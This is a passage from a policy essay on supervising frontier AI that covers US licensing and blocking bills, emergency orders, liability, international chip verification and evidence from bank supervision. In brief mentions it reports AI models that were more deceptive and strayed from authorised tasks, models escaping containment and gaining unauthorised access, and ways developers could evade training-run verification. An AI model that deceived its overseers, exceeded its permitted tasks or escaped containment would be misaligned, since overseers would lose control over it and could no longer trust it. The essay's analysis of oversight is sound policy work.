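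The formula treats a company as one person with a good estimate of the odds. In practice, the manager who skips the test may collect a bonus this year, while shareholders pay the fine three years later. Personal responsibility for senior managers, which FINMA wanted for Swiss banks, addresses this problem better than a larger fine on the company. The gain also isn't always $50 million. A developer that believes the whole race depends on its next release may value that release so highly that only a power to stop it would work.

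### Fable 5 and GPT-6.1 Astra

In 2026 the American government kept a frontier model off the market without any law designed for the purpose. On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order on AI cybersecurity that expressly rejected mandatory licensing and preclearance. It also cut the government's early access to certain frontier models to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, as Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) explains. The same month, export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

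Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company supplies a technology to people abroad, or in some cases to foreign nationals in the United States. The department can impose the requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect, and Congress has exempted these decisions from most ordinary judicial review. A company that cannot quickly tell which of its users are foreign may have to switch a model off for everyone.

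The power is fast, which a supervisor would want in an emergency. But officials using it do not have to show that a model is unsafe, set an expiry date or explain what the developer must fix. Congress designed the controls to keep technology away from foreign adversaries, so they are a poor way to decide whether Americans should have a model.

This episode may have influenced the "voluntary" framework that followed in August. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. A company that remembers Fable 5 will think hard before declining. It would also find it difficult to appeal against a request it was officially free to refuse, a legal problem it would not have under an open licensing law.

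OpenAI itself cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, according to Reuters (September 2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

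In this case, the people who had the evidence could act on it themselves, without going to court. This reflects well on OpenAI's process, but it is only one case. A replacement was ready within weeks, so the delay was probably much easier to accept than a year's wait would have been. Outsiders also cannot tell how strict the standard was, or how narrowly earlier models had passed it. A supervisor could let developers make such decisions first, provided that it saw the same results and could order a delay if a company chose to go ahead.

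### The three bills

In 2023 OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts that position with the federal government's later hostility to regulation. Congress is now considering licensing again. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

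| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Representative Trahan |
| **Stage** | Announced 3 December | Discussion draft | Revised in November |
| **Licence before release** | Yes | No, but models must meet government standards | No, and no binding federal safety standards |
| **Who tests** | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organisations |
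| **Blocking power** | Government can refuse approval | Commerce Secretary can block an unacceptably dangerous release | Emergency orders, as set out in July |
| **Stronger state laws** | Survive | Survive | Survive, unlike in July |

A licence and a blocking power differ most clearly when the evidence is inconclusive. A licensing law keeps a model in the laboratory until officials approve it, while a blocking power lets it go out unless they object. The two may often lead to the same decision on hacking ability, where tests are fairly informative, but they may not on loss of control. Anyone who thinks an untested danger should count against a model has a reason to prefer MONITOR.

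A licence also depends more heavily on the staff who grant it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different federal framework, warns that a release requirement is only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the government's testing centre. With $10 million a year, the centre could hold up safe models for months or approve dangerous ones after a cursory review. The paper adds that with only about five frontier laboratories, testing by the government itself, the approach SAFE takes, might be faster and more independent than building a private market of assessors.

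SAFE is also the only one of the three bills that would directly control the pace of development. CAISI could require a company to limit how quickly its models' capabilities grow, or the resources that go into building them, and could demand a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research. They consider SAFE the strongest of the bills, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. FRONTIER lost its bipartisan sponsorship when its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, did not formally join the new version.

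SAFE's weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. OpenAI aims to have AI doing a significant share of its research by then.

The bills' treatment of state law has changed quickly. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September Senate draft combined a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. In July, FRONTIER would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk, a provision aimed at laws such as SB 53. All three bills now leave stronger state laws alone. Jacobs describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline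 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). States could then act while Congress argued, or if a future Commerce Secretary declined to use the federal powers.

None of the three is law, and Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of MONITOR only on 3 December. But Congress can work faster than its reputation suggests. Obernolte and Trahan introduced FRONTIER seven weeks after releasing their discussion draft, which the essay *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject.

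### What would trigger an emergency order

Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Like SB 53, the bill counts only harm from a single incident, and it uses the same thresholds for catastrophe. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the earlier discussion draft did not have the single-incident condition. Under that condition, a model likely to cause 20 separate attacks, each causing $100 million in property damage, would not meet the $1 billion threshold, although the total would be $2 billion.

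The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "imminent" less strictly than the word sounds. Under the Act, an imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is one that is foreseeable and material. An official could argue that a foreseeable risk is already present, even if nobody expects the disaster itself for a year. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless. Courts would have to decide, probably during an emergency. Lawmakers could settle the question now by stating how likely the harm must be and within what period.

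The same bill requires outside verifiers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with a level of risk that would cause a less useful one to fail. Economists would find this sensible, but the benefits go largely to the company and its customers, while the risk falls on everybody.

Anthropic has drafted a bill under which the Commerce Department would ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage (Neely 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* adds that this would effectively make the department the only agency able to stop a model. Neely credits the company with proposing a test that a court can enforce, but objects that regulated companies tend to set standards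 they can meet. The objection is fair, though the bill's thresholds for deaths and damage are close to those already in California's law.

### Appeals and wrongful blocking

Officials who can block releases will sometimes block a safe model. Suppose developers release 200 models, ten of which are dangerous, and a quick test flags 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the safe ones. If officials blocked every model the test flagged, they would block eight dangerous models and 19 safe ones, so most of their orders would be mistakes.

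They could give the flagged models another test with the same accuracy. If its errors were independent of the first test's, about six dangerous models and two safe ones would remain blocked. Most of the wrongly blocked models would be cleared, but so would roughly two dangerous ones. Real tests of AI models often share blind spots, so the improvement would be smaller.

FRONTIER's July procedure suits such a sequence. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving notice and a chance to repair the fault, unless the danger was too imminent to allow either. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. Every order would have to state its basis, the restrictions, and the conditions for lifting it.

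The developer could ask for a fast administrative hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to the federal court in Washington. Congress would receive every order. The bill would also have made this process the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would have prevented officials from using export controls for that purpose, though an official who cited foreign espionage instead of the real reason might still have avoided the hearing.

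Requiring a judge to approve an order before it takes effect, as Anthropic suggests, gives companies more protection against a hostile administration. But it takes time, and judges have little experience reading safety evaluations. Whether to require approval first should depend on how much harm a delay would do. A company can hold back an unreleased model for a few days while a judge reads the evidence. But if agents are already attacking outside computers, officials need to act within the hour and defend the order afterwards.

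Some of the evidence will be too sensitive to publish, but the developer still needs to see enough to answer it, and officials should not be able to win a case with evidence the other side has never seen. Courts already let cleared lawyers examine classified material in private, and an AI law could allow the same.

A company that loses $450 million to a mistaken 45-day order has a reasonable claim to compensation for part of the loss. Having to pay would make officials think before signing an order, but it could also deter them from signing orders that are needed. Paying only for orders that officials issued in bad faith, or kept in force after the danger had passed, would avoid most of this deterrent effect.

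### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay the people it harms, and it does not depend on an official noticing the danger in advance. After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, state lawmakers moved away from liability and towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Lawmakers are now proposing liability again. SAFE would make developers responsible when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and a House Democrat has circulated a separate draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

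The SAFE rule would closely fit the attack on Hugging Face. Under ordinary negligence law, the victim would probably have to prove that OpenAI had been careless, using records that OpenAI holds. A rule based on what the model did would remove much of that burden. The word "unintended" is the main difficulty, because a developer might argue that a customer had asked for the action. The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harms as the way to attach consequences to a developer's other duties. It criticises the framework it reviewed for leaving liability as a single principle without a workable standard.

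Liability deters companies least when the possible harm is greatest. A company with $100 billion in assets that creates a 1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion disaster exposes the public to an expected loss of $10 billion. Because the company cannot lose more than it owns, its own expected loss is $1 billion, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. After the worst disasters, there may also be no functioning court to hear a claim.

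Compulsory insurance can close part of the gap. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster would want to inspect the developer, and could charge careless developers higher premiums. American nuclear operators carry about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all of them must contribute, which raises the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps their liability at that total. Because each operator may have to help pay for the others' accidents, each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. AI developers in a similar pool would have a reason to report a reckless rival to the supervisor.

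Nuclear insurers can study decades of operating records, but there is no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. One flaw in a widely used model could also bring claims from thousands of customers on the same day, which is the kind of risk insurers most dislike. If lawmakers required cover that no insurer would sell, they would in effect ban frontier AI. They could avoid this by having the government guarantee losses above a certain amount, but taxpayers would then bear the largest losses, and the developer would again have too little reason to prevent them.

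## Coordinating supervision across states and countries

A developer can move its work to a place where a supervisor's orders don't apply. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI faced questions from federal, state and European authorities. A company that wanted less scrutiny could run its next evaluations in a country where no authority would question it.

Rules that apply where a company sells its models are hard to escape, because leaving the market means losing the customers. Training and internal use are easier to move. A company can rent chips abroad and let its researchers in San Francisco connect to them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, warns of "compute havens" that would attract this work the way tax havens attract profits. Coordination therefore matters most before a model is released, when existing laws are weakest.

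### Federal and state authority in the United States

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump warned states not to regulate AI and told the Justice Department to challenge their laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, and a general override needs an act of Congress. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly passing AI laws anyway.

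In June 2026, OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the common core of the California, New York and Illinois laws, then stop states from regulating the same risks. In the same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act with a three-year override of state laws, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to a fact sheet from Trahan (2026), the draft would "federalize" the three state laws, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override them.

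The sponsors narrowed the override before introducing the FRONTIER Act in July, according to Capitol Releases, but the new wording was ambiguous too. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting on catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that this barred California from enforcing SB 53, while California could reply that a law already in force was not new. States would have kept their general laws, probably including the unfair competition and nuisance laws behind California's suit against OpenAI. They could still have regulated businesses that use AI, protected children and set rules for their own purchases.

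The July bill also let state attorneys general opt in to receive assessment reports on the largest developers and sue for federal penalties. However, if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would pause. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore sue it and proceed slowly.

The best argument for a federal override of state laws is that a catastrophe would not stay in one state. The federal government has classified intelligence, secure computers and weapons experts that no state can match, and it negotiates with other countries. Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that a national framework would strengthen America's ability to lead abroad. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, puts more weight on innovation. He told senators that "a patchwork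 of state regulations is anti-innovation," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Budd, Commerce Committee Colleagues Highlight Need to Bolster U.S. leadership*.

The rules for frontier developers still differ little between jurisdictions. The three states share a compute threshold, and CSIS found four measures, including a safety framework, that recur in state bills and foreign rules. A developer with 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. Emergency orders are a better argument for federal control than these differences are. If California gained the shutdown powers that its governor's report recommends, officials whom Ohio voters did not elect could order a San Francisco company to switch off a model that Ohio hospitals rely on.

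The best argument for state supervision is that states have acted and Congress has not. States can also try different rules, and they provide a second check if a federal supervisor becomes too close to the industry. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted by the Washington Examiner, complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* argued that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

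Timing is also a problem because, as the Institute for Security and Technology warns, Congress could override state laws before the federal replacement is working. The July bill gave officials 180 days to write the requirements for safety frameworks and large developers at least a year to publish one. If the override had applied immediately, and courts had read it as covering SB 53, Californians could have lost a working law and waited a year for its replacement.

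Congress could avoid this by delaying any override until the federal rules are in force. It could also divide the powers in dispute, letting states demand more reports and audits than the federal minimum while one federal authority issues emergency orders. States would be entitled to request those orders. LawAI, a legal research group, opposed passing the June draft as written but would welcome a version with a narrower override and stronger federal powers.

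As of December 2026, no federal law overrides the states' frontier AI laws. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in September that Congress was unlikely to act before the midterm elections. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, according to Targeted News Service. Unlike the Senate draft from September, the updated bill would leave stronger state laws in place, as would the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Unless a court intervenes, the New York and Illinois laws will take effect in January alongside California's.

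### Accepting another country's tests

Developers do not want to take the same test in a dozen countries, and few countries have enough experts to run it. Under mutual recognition, each country tests its own firms and the others accept the result. American and European aviation regulators already accept much of each other's work on new aircraft.

For this to work with AI, countries would have to agree on which dangers to test for, how much time and computing power to spend, and which safeguards to switch off. Each would need to see enough of the others' evidence to judge it, so they would have to share secrets about models and dangerous capabilities. Developers would have to tell every participating country when they changed a model.

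Each country should also keep the right to make its own assessment, so that one regulator's error isn't repeated by all the others. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash in 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did, and European regulators later did their own review before letting it fly again.

Governments have taken some first steps toward coordinating supervision. In 2024 ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, and the British and American institutes promised to carry out at least one joint test. Belfield points out that if the institutes agree on a testing procedure and their governments require it, they will have created an international standard.

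The problem with mutual recognition is that it would mainly mean other countries accepting American results, because most frontier developers outside China are American. The American testing centre has far less money than Britain's AISI, so Britain would be relying on a weaker tester than its own.

If one institute accepted another's results instead of running its own tests, a second opinion would also be lost. Two institutes that each catch half of all dangerous faults would together catch three quarters if their mistakes were independent, but only half if one relied on the other's results. Real tests share some blind spots, so the loss would be smaller, but they can still disagree. AISI's and OpenAI's tests ranked two models in opposite orders. It would be better to divide the work by subject, with one institute leading on biological weapons, for example, and another on loss of control.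 All of them should be able to see the evidence and repeat a test that looked wrong.

Somebody must also check the testers. Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed an international organisation, partly modelled on the UN's civil aviation agency, that would certify countries' regulatory systems. Other countries could stop accepting test results from a country that lost its certificate.

### Belfield's four institutions

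Belfield proposes that an international body examine companies and data centres directly. The plan starts with domestic rules tied to training compute. A developer would notify its government before a training run above a threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP. Later rules would require the developer to submit a safety case before starting the run. Large data centres would report how customers used their chips, and outside testers would examine models during and after training. Eventually officials could refuse permission for a training run or a release.

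An International AI Agency would then bring countries' rules into line. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safeguards, inspects facilities and helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully. The AI agency would set standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of frontier AI, for instance by helping poorer countries obtain computing power. It could begin by checking whether companies had published what they promised. Inspections would come much later, since even the IAEA, founded in 1957, did not agree on its model for inspections until the early 1970s.

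A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would give countries a reason to cooperate. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that complied with the agency's safeguards.

Finally, the United States and its allies would partner with companies to train frontier models at a few heavily guarded sites. Belfield argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving frontier AI to large companies or to separate national projects. But the partnership would create a conflict of interest, since governments would be supervising a project in which they had invested money and prestige.

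### Why a country would join for chips

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control. The key chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a handful of governments could run the agreement.

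A country could not avoid the rules for long by stockpiling, because newer chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. The United Arab Emirates, which imports its advanced chips, would have a strong reason to accept safeguards, though it might well resent them. Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have long complained that it allows some countries to have a dangerous technology while denying it to others.

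Chips offer less leverage over China, which already faces export controls and is building its own chip industry. Belfield expects the agency to begin without China, but argues that the agreement would at least offer China a way out of the controls. That incentive works only if the United States is willing to trade chips for safeguards. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The announced terms included no commitments about how the buyers would train their models.

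The plan also assumes that the most capable models will keep needing the most computing power. In 2024, Belfield thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP might be possible by 2030, using about as much electricity as a city of a million people. A project that size would be hard to hide. But most of this year's Claude models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, so an international limit on single runs could miss much of the frontier. Negotiators should also consider a limit on the total computing power a company uses for AI development in a year.

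### How to verify a limit on training

Suppose several countries agree to require an international review before any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. Inspectors cannot measure a secret run directly, but they can work out its maximum possible size from the number of chips and how long those chips were free.

First, manufacturers give each advanced chip a unique number, and sellers report every transfer to a registry. Belfield suggests that reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start. If the registry shows 100,000 H100s at one site, officials can calculate that the site would need about 234 days to reach the limit with every chip running at half its peak speed.

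Officials then audit the registry by asking to see chips chosen at random. Smugglers would need about 25,000 chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. If they have taken that many from a registry of one million, checking 120 chips gives officials a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. For a registry of ten million, officials need to check about 1,200 to have the same chance.

Data-centre reports show how a site used its chips. If the owner of the 100,000 chips can prove that customers used 80 per cent of the available time over a year, the remaining 20 per cent could supply at most about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is less than a third of the limit, so inspectors do not need to know what happened in those hours. But four such sites could together exceed the limit if a company found a way to spread one training run across them, so countries would have to combine their reports.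 A 2023 US executive order required developers to report large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

A company could also label secret training as work for customers. Reinforcement learning makes this easier because a model spends much of that training producing answers, which can look like ordinary use from outside. To detect this, an auditor could send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared job may respond late, and the auditor learns nothing about the job.

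A timed puzzle can also reveal where a chip is, because no signal travels faster than light. A testing station near the chip's expected location will wait at least 53 milliseconds for the answer if the chip is actually 8,000 kilometres away. Belfield puts the extra delay at a few microseconds, which greatly understates how easy the delay would be to notice.

Inspectors visit the largest sites to count the equipment and check that nobody has tampered with it. Belfield would limit visits to randomly chosen chips and racks to protect trade secrets. How often inspectors visit matters as much as how thorough they are. If a visit has a 50 per cent chance of catching a secret run in progress, inspectors who come every three months will miss half of all three-month runs. Monthly visits raise the chance of detection to 87.5 per cent, provided that each visit's chance is independent of the others.

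Interviews can expose a false record that looks complete. Inspectors might ask three engineers separately what a cluster was used for in March, then compare their answers with the logs and electricity bills. The IAEA visits sites and also interviews scientists and employees.

| Step | Can governments do it now? | How a developer or country could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip records** | Yes, for new chips | Use smuggled chips, older unregistered ones or chips made outside the agreement |
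| **Data-centre reports** | Yes, if a law requires them | Mislabel training, or split it among sites too small to report |
| **Remote puzzles** | Only in trials | Extract a chip's secret key and answer from another machine |
| **Inspection** | Yes, at home or among willing allies | Hide a site, or stop work before a visit |
| **Staff interviews** | Yes, with legal protection for staff | Coach witnesses, or let few people see the whole project |

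The reporting threshold for data centres determines how hard it is to split a training run across unreported sites. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a licence for any data centre or cloud provider above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. About 100 H100s can reach that speed, and they would need more than three years to carry out 10²⁵ FLOP. A site that small is no threat alone, but a company trying to hide 25,000 chips would have to spread them across about 250 sites below the threshold. However, many universities and ordinary businesses would also need a licence. Governments could ask small sites only to register their chips and require detailed reports from large ones.

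The steps are most useful together, because a hidden site needs chips that are missing from somebody's records, a lot of electricity, and staff who might talk. They would not catch a developer that distilled a dangerous model with little computing power, so countries would still need to test models and exchange incident reports.

### Current diplomacy

Governments are still discussing principles. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

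The G20 is a sensible place to start because both the United States and China belong to it. But its declarations are not binding, so the compact's effect will depend largely on whether it names who will carry out the checks. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. Britain may therefore ask other countries to support independent checks while its own AISI still relies on developers' permission.

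China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. If lawmakers interpret "whole life cycle" literally, the standards will cover training and internal use, which many Western rules barely address. In the same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay suggests that the fear of losing control extends beyond the West, although countries would find it much harder to admit foreign inspectors than to share that fear.

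Singapore has proposed a UN convention, which, unlike a G20 declaration, would legally bind the countries that ratified it. But the countries with frontier developers could stay out. The UN's scientific panel advises governments and does not negotiate for them. Its study of the OpenAI incident points to a more modest option, shared incident reporting, which supervisors could begin without waiting for a treaty, an agency or a chip registry.

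### Rivalry and the record of arms inspection

President Trump's objection that pacing would be a gift to China rests on the serious argument that a country which slows down will lose to a rival that only pretends to. The Soviet Union and the United States faced the same problem with weapons that could have destroyed them both.

For decades the Soviet Union treated foreign inspectors as spies. In talks on a nuclear test ban in 1963, it offered up to three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. The two countries settled on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect cheating from a distance. The treaty left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. In 1972 they agreed to limit missiles, which satellites could count, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

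The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspection in 1987, in a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that let each side watch the other destroy them. The two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each kept resident inspectors at a missile plant in the other's territory. Their rivalry had limited what they could agree on and delayed inspection by a generation, but it had not prevented agreement.

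The same history shows that states can break agreements that lack verification. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Companies can also resist inspection. Belfield recounts that American drug companies lobbied against a plan to verify the ban in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets. AI developers have at least as many secrets to protect. Even successful inspection can end, as it did under the New START nuclear treaty. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

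Inspectors would find it harder to identify forbidden uses of AI chips than forbidden missiles. Satellite images can show a large data centre and its power supply, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The missile treaty abolished a whole class of weapon, so a single missile of that class proved a violation. Countries will keep using AI chips for thousands of legitimate purposes, and inspectors would have to distinguish those from the forbidden one.

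The other difference is time, since the superpowers took 24 years to get from the 1963 test ban to resident inspectors, while AI developers now release new models every few months. An early agreement with China would therefore have to rely mainly on things each side can observe without the other's permission, such as construction, electricity use and chip sales. Governments can also fund better remote checks now and test them in allied data centres. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests partly because nobody could verify a ban on them from far away. AI negotiators will face the same choice about what to leave out if their leaders are ready to make an agreement before the verification tools are ready.

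## Judging whether supervision works

Counting AI catastrophes is a poor way to judge whether supervision makes them less likely, because they are rare with or without it. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent a year without supervision and 1 per cent with it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 82 per cent without supervision and 90 per cent with it, so such a decade is weak evidence either way. Even though supervision halves the annual risk in this example, it would take about 108 years without a catastrophe before that record was three times as likely with supervision as without it.

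A lack of reported incidents may also mean that nobody looked for them, or that someone chose not to report them. In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed models escaping containment, and warned that other developers may have had such incidents without disclosing them. By September, according to Mission Local, Meta had also disclosed unauthorised access by its own systems.

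To judge a supervisor, Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather know how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them, before a stop became necessary, than how many releases it blocked. The number of blocked releases is hard to interpret. Six in a year could mean that the supervisor is vigilant or that developers have become careless, while zero could mean that the supervisor is inattentive or that it has persuaded companies to fix their models earlier.

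Supervision can be judged by the supervisor's activity, by changes in companies' behaviour, and by changes in risk. Activity includes inspections and reports, and there can be a lot of it before a collapse. The Swiss regulator carried out 108 reviews at Credit Suisse before the bank collapsed. Behaviour changes when companies do something they would not otherwise have done, as factories in the Gujarat experiment did when they cut their pollution. Risk is the hardest to measure. Researchers usually have to estimate it from something that tends to come before the harm, such as bad loans before a bank failure, and AI has no agreed equivalent.

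### Banks that received more attention

The best causal evidence comes from banking, where researchers can compare many firms that file detailed accounts. But supervisors spend the most time on large and troubled banks, so a simple comparison could make supervision look like the cause of the trouble.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by using Federal Reserve district boundaries, which date from 1913. Each of the 12 Federal Reserve Banks supervises the banking groups headquartered in its district and concentrates on the largest. A group that ranks fourth by size in one district might rank only tenth in another, so two similar banks can receive very different amounts of attention because of where they are.

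The researchers used data from 1991 to 2014 to match top-ranked banks, roughly the five largest in each district, with lower-ranked banks in other districts. The matched banks were similar in size, complexity, type of business and market share, among other things. Supervisors' time records, available from 2006, showed that the top-ranked banks received about twice as many hours of supervision.

In the 2019 version of the paper, Hirtle and colleagues found that the top-ranked banks had about a quarter fewer bad loans in the main comparison, or roughly 1.4 per cent of lending instead of 1.9 per cent. That difference was only weakly significant, and other estimates were as low as 15 per cent. The banks' earnings were also 40 per cent less volatile, yet they were about as profitable as their matches and grew no more slowly. The benefits appeared mainly in downturns, so the extra supervision would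 have seemed to achieve little in a good year.

Too few of these banks failed for the researchers to measure failures directly. They also could not rule out other differences between the groups. For example, a bank that dominates its region may be more careful because it has a more valuable business to protect. The comparison does not show which of the supervisors' actions helped, and the amount of extra attention is uncertain. An earlier version of the research, on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2016), put it at 15 to 50 per cent more hours. The evidence that attention reduces risk is stronger than the evidence on how much each extra hour achieves.

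### Savings institutions that lost their supervisors

In 1983 the office that supervised savings and loan associations in Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas at a few months' notice. These lenders, also called thrifts, took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers. Of the 48 people in the office's supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move, leaving only two field agents to watch almost 500 thrifts. Normal supervision did not return for about two years.

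The rules stayed the same throughout, so this is an unusually clean test of supervision itself. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) compared the district's federally chartered thrifts with those elsewhere, before and after the move. Until the move, risky property lending had followed the same trend in both groups.

Afterwards, risky lending as a share of assets rose about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the affected district, according to Kandrac and Schlusche's 2018 draft. By the end of 1985 the difference exceeded 7 points. The affected thrifts also grew 15 to 21 per cent more.

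Oil prices and a Texan property boom don't seem to explain this, because the result held when the researchers left Texas out and when they compared Arkansas with Missouri, neither of which depended much on oil. Commercial banks in the same district, which had different supervisors, showed no such change.

The thrifts' reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, rose by 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of assets compared with thrifts elsewhere. But the increase came from accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without those items, their capital fell by about 1 per cent of assets. An AI supervisor that relied on developers' own safety scores could similarly see those scores improve while the danger grew.

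Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risk raised the odds of failure by 30 per cent, causing about 24 additional failures at a cost of $5.4 billion to the deposit insurance fund. These figures are less certain than the lending results because they assume that risky assets led to failure just as they did at thrifts elsewhere. In early 1986 other districts lent 250 staff for a six-week inspection campaign. The increase in risk-taking stopped when they arrived, though the thrifts still held their earlier risky loans.

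### How far this applies to AI

The effect probably runs in the same direction for AI developers. Companies that profit from risk tend to take more of it when nobody is checking, even if the written rules stay the same. The thrift case also shows why staffing matters, since a legislature can pass a demanding AI law and still get very little supervision if the agency loses its experts.

The finding that supervision does not reduce banks' profits or growth is harder to apply to AI developers. A bank that lends carefully avoids losses of its own, and the savings can pay for the extra caution. An AI developer that delays a model may lose customers to a rival, while most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to other people.

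The size of the effects in banking does not carry over to AI either, because bank supervisors have long experience and know what a bad loan looks like. Hirtle and colleagues also had to leave out the very largest banks, because no similar bank received less attention and could serve as a comparison. Frontier AI developers pose the same problem, since there are only a handful and any serious scheme would supervise all of them.

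Time matters too. Hirtle and colleagues measured the volatility of earnings over the following eight quarters, by which time an AI developer would have replaced its models several times. When inspectors reached the thrifts two years late, they could still examine the loans, and the insurance fund could repay depositors. After the same delay at an AI company, somebody might already have stolen a dangerous model's weights, and no fund could get them back.

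An AI supervisor could get faster evidence of whether supervision works by choosing some of its inspections at random. Suppose developers set up 800 internal cybersecurity tests in a year. The supervisor inspects a random 400 during preparation, then checks all 800 for an internet connection that should not be there. If 20 of the inspected tests and 40 of the others have one, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The gap would understate the benefit if the prospect of an inspection made staff more careful on all the tests. The supervisor would have this result within a year, though it would measure behaviour rather than the risk of catastrophe.

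### What developers promised and did

No comparable study exists for AI developers. Researchers have instead scored their promises and public disclosures.

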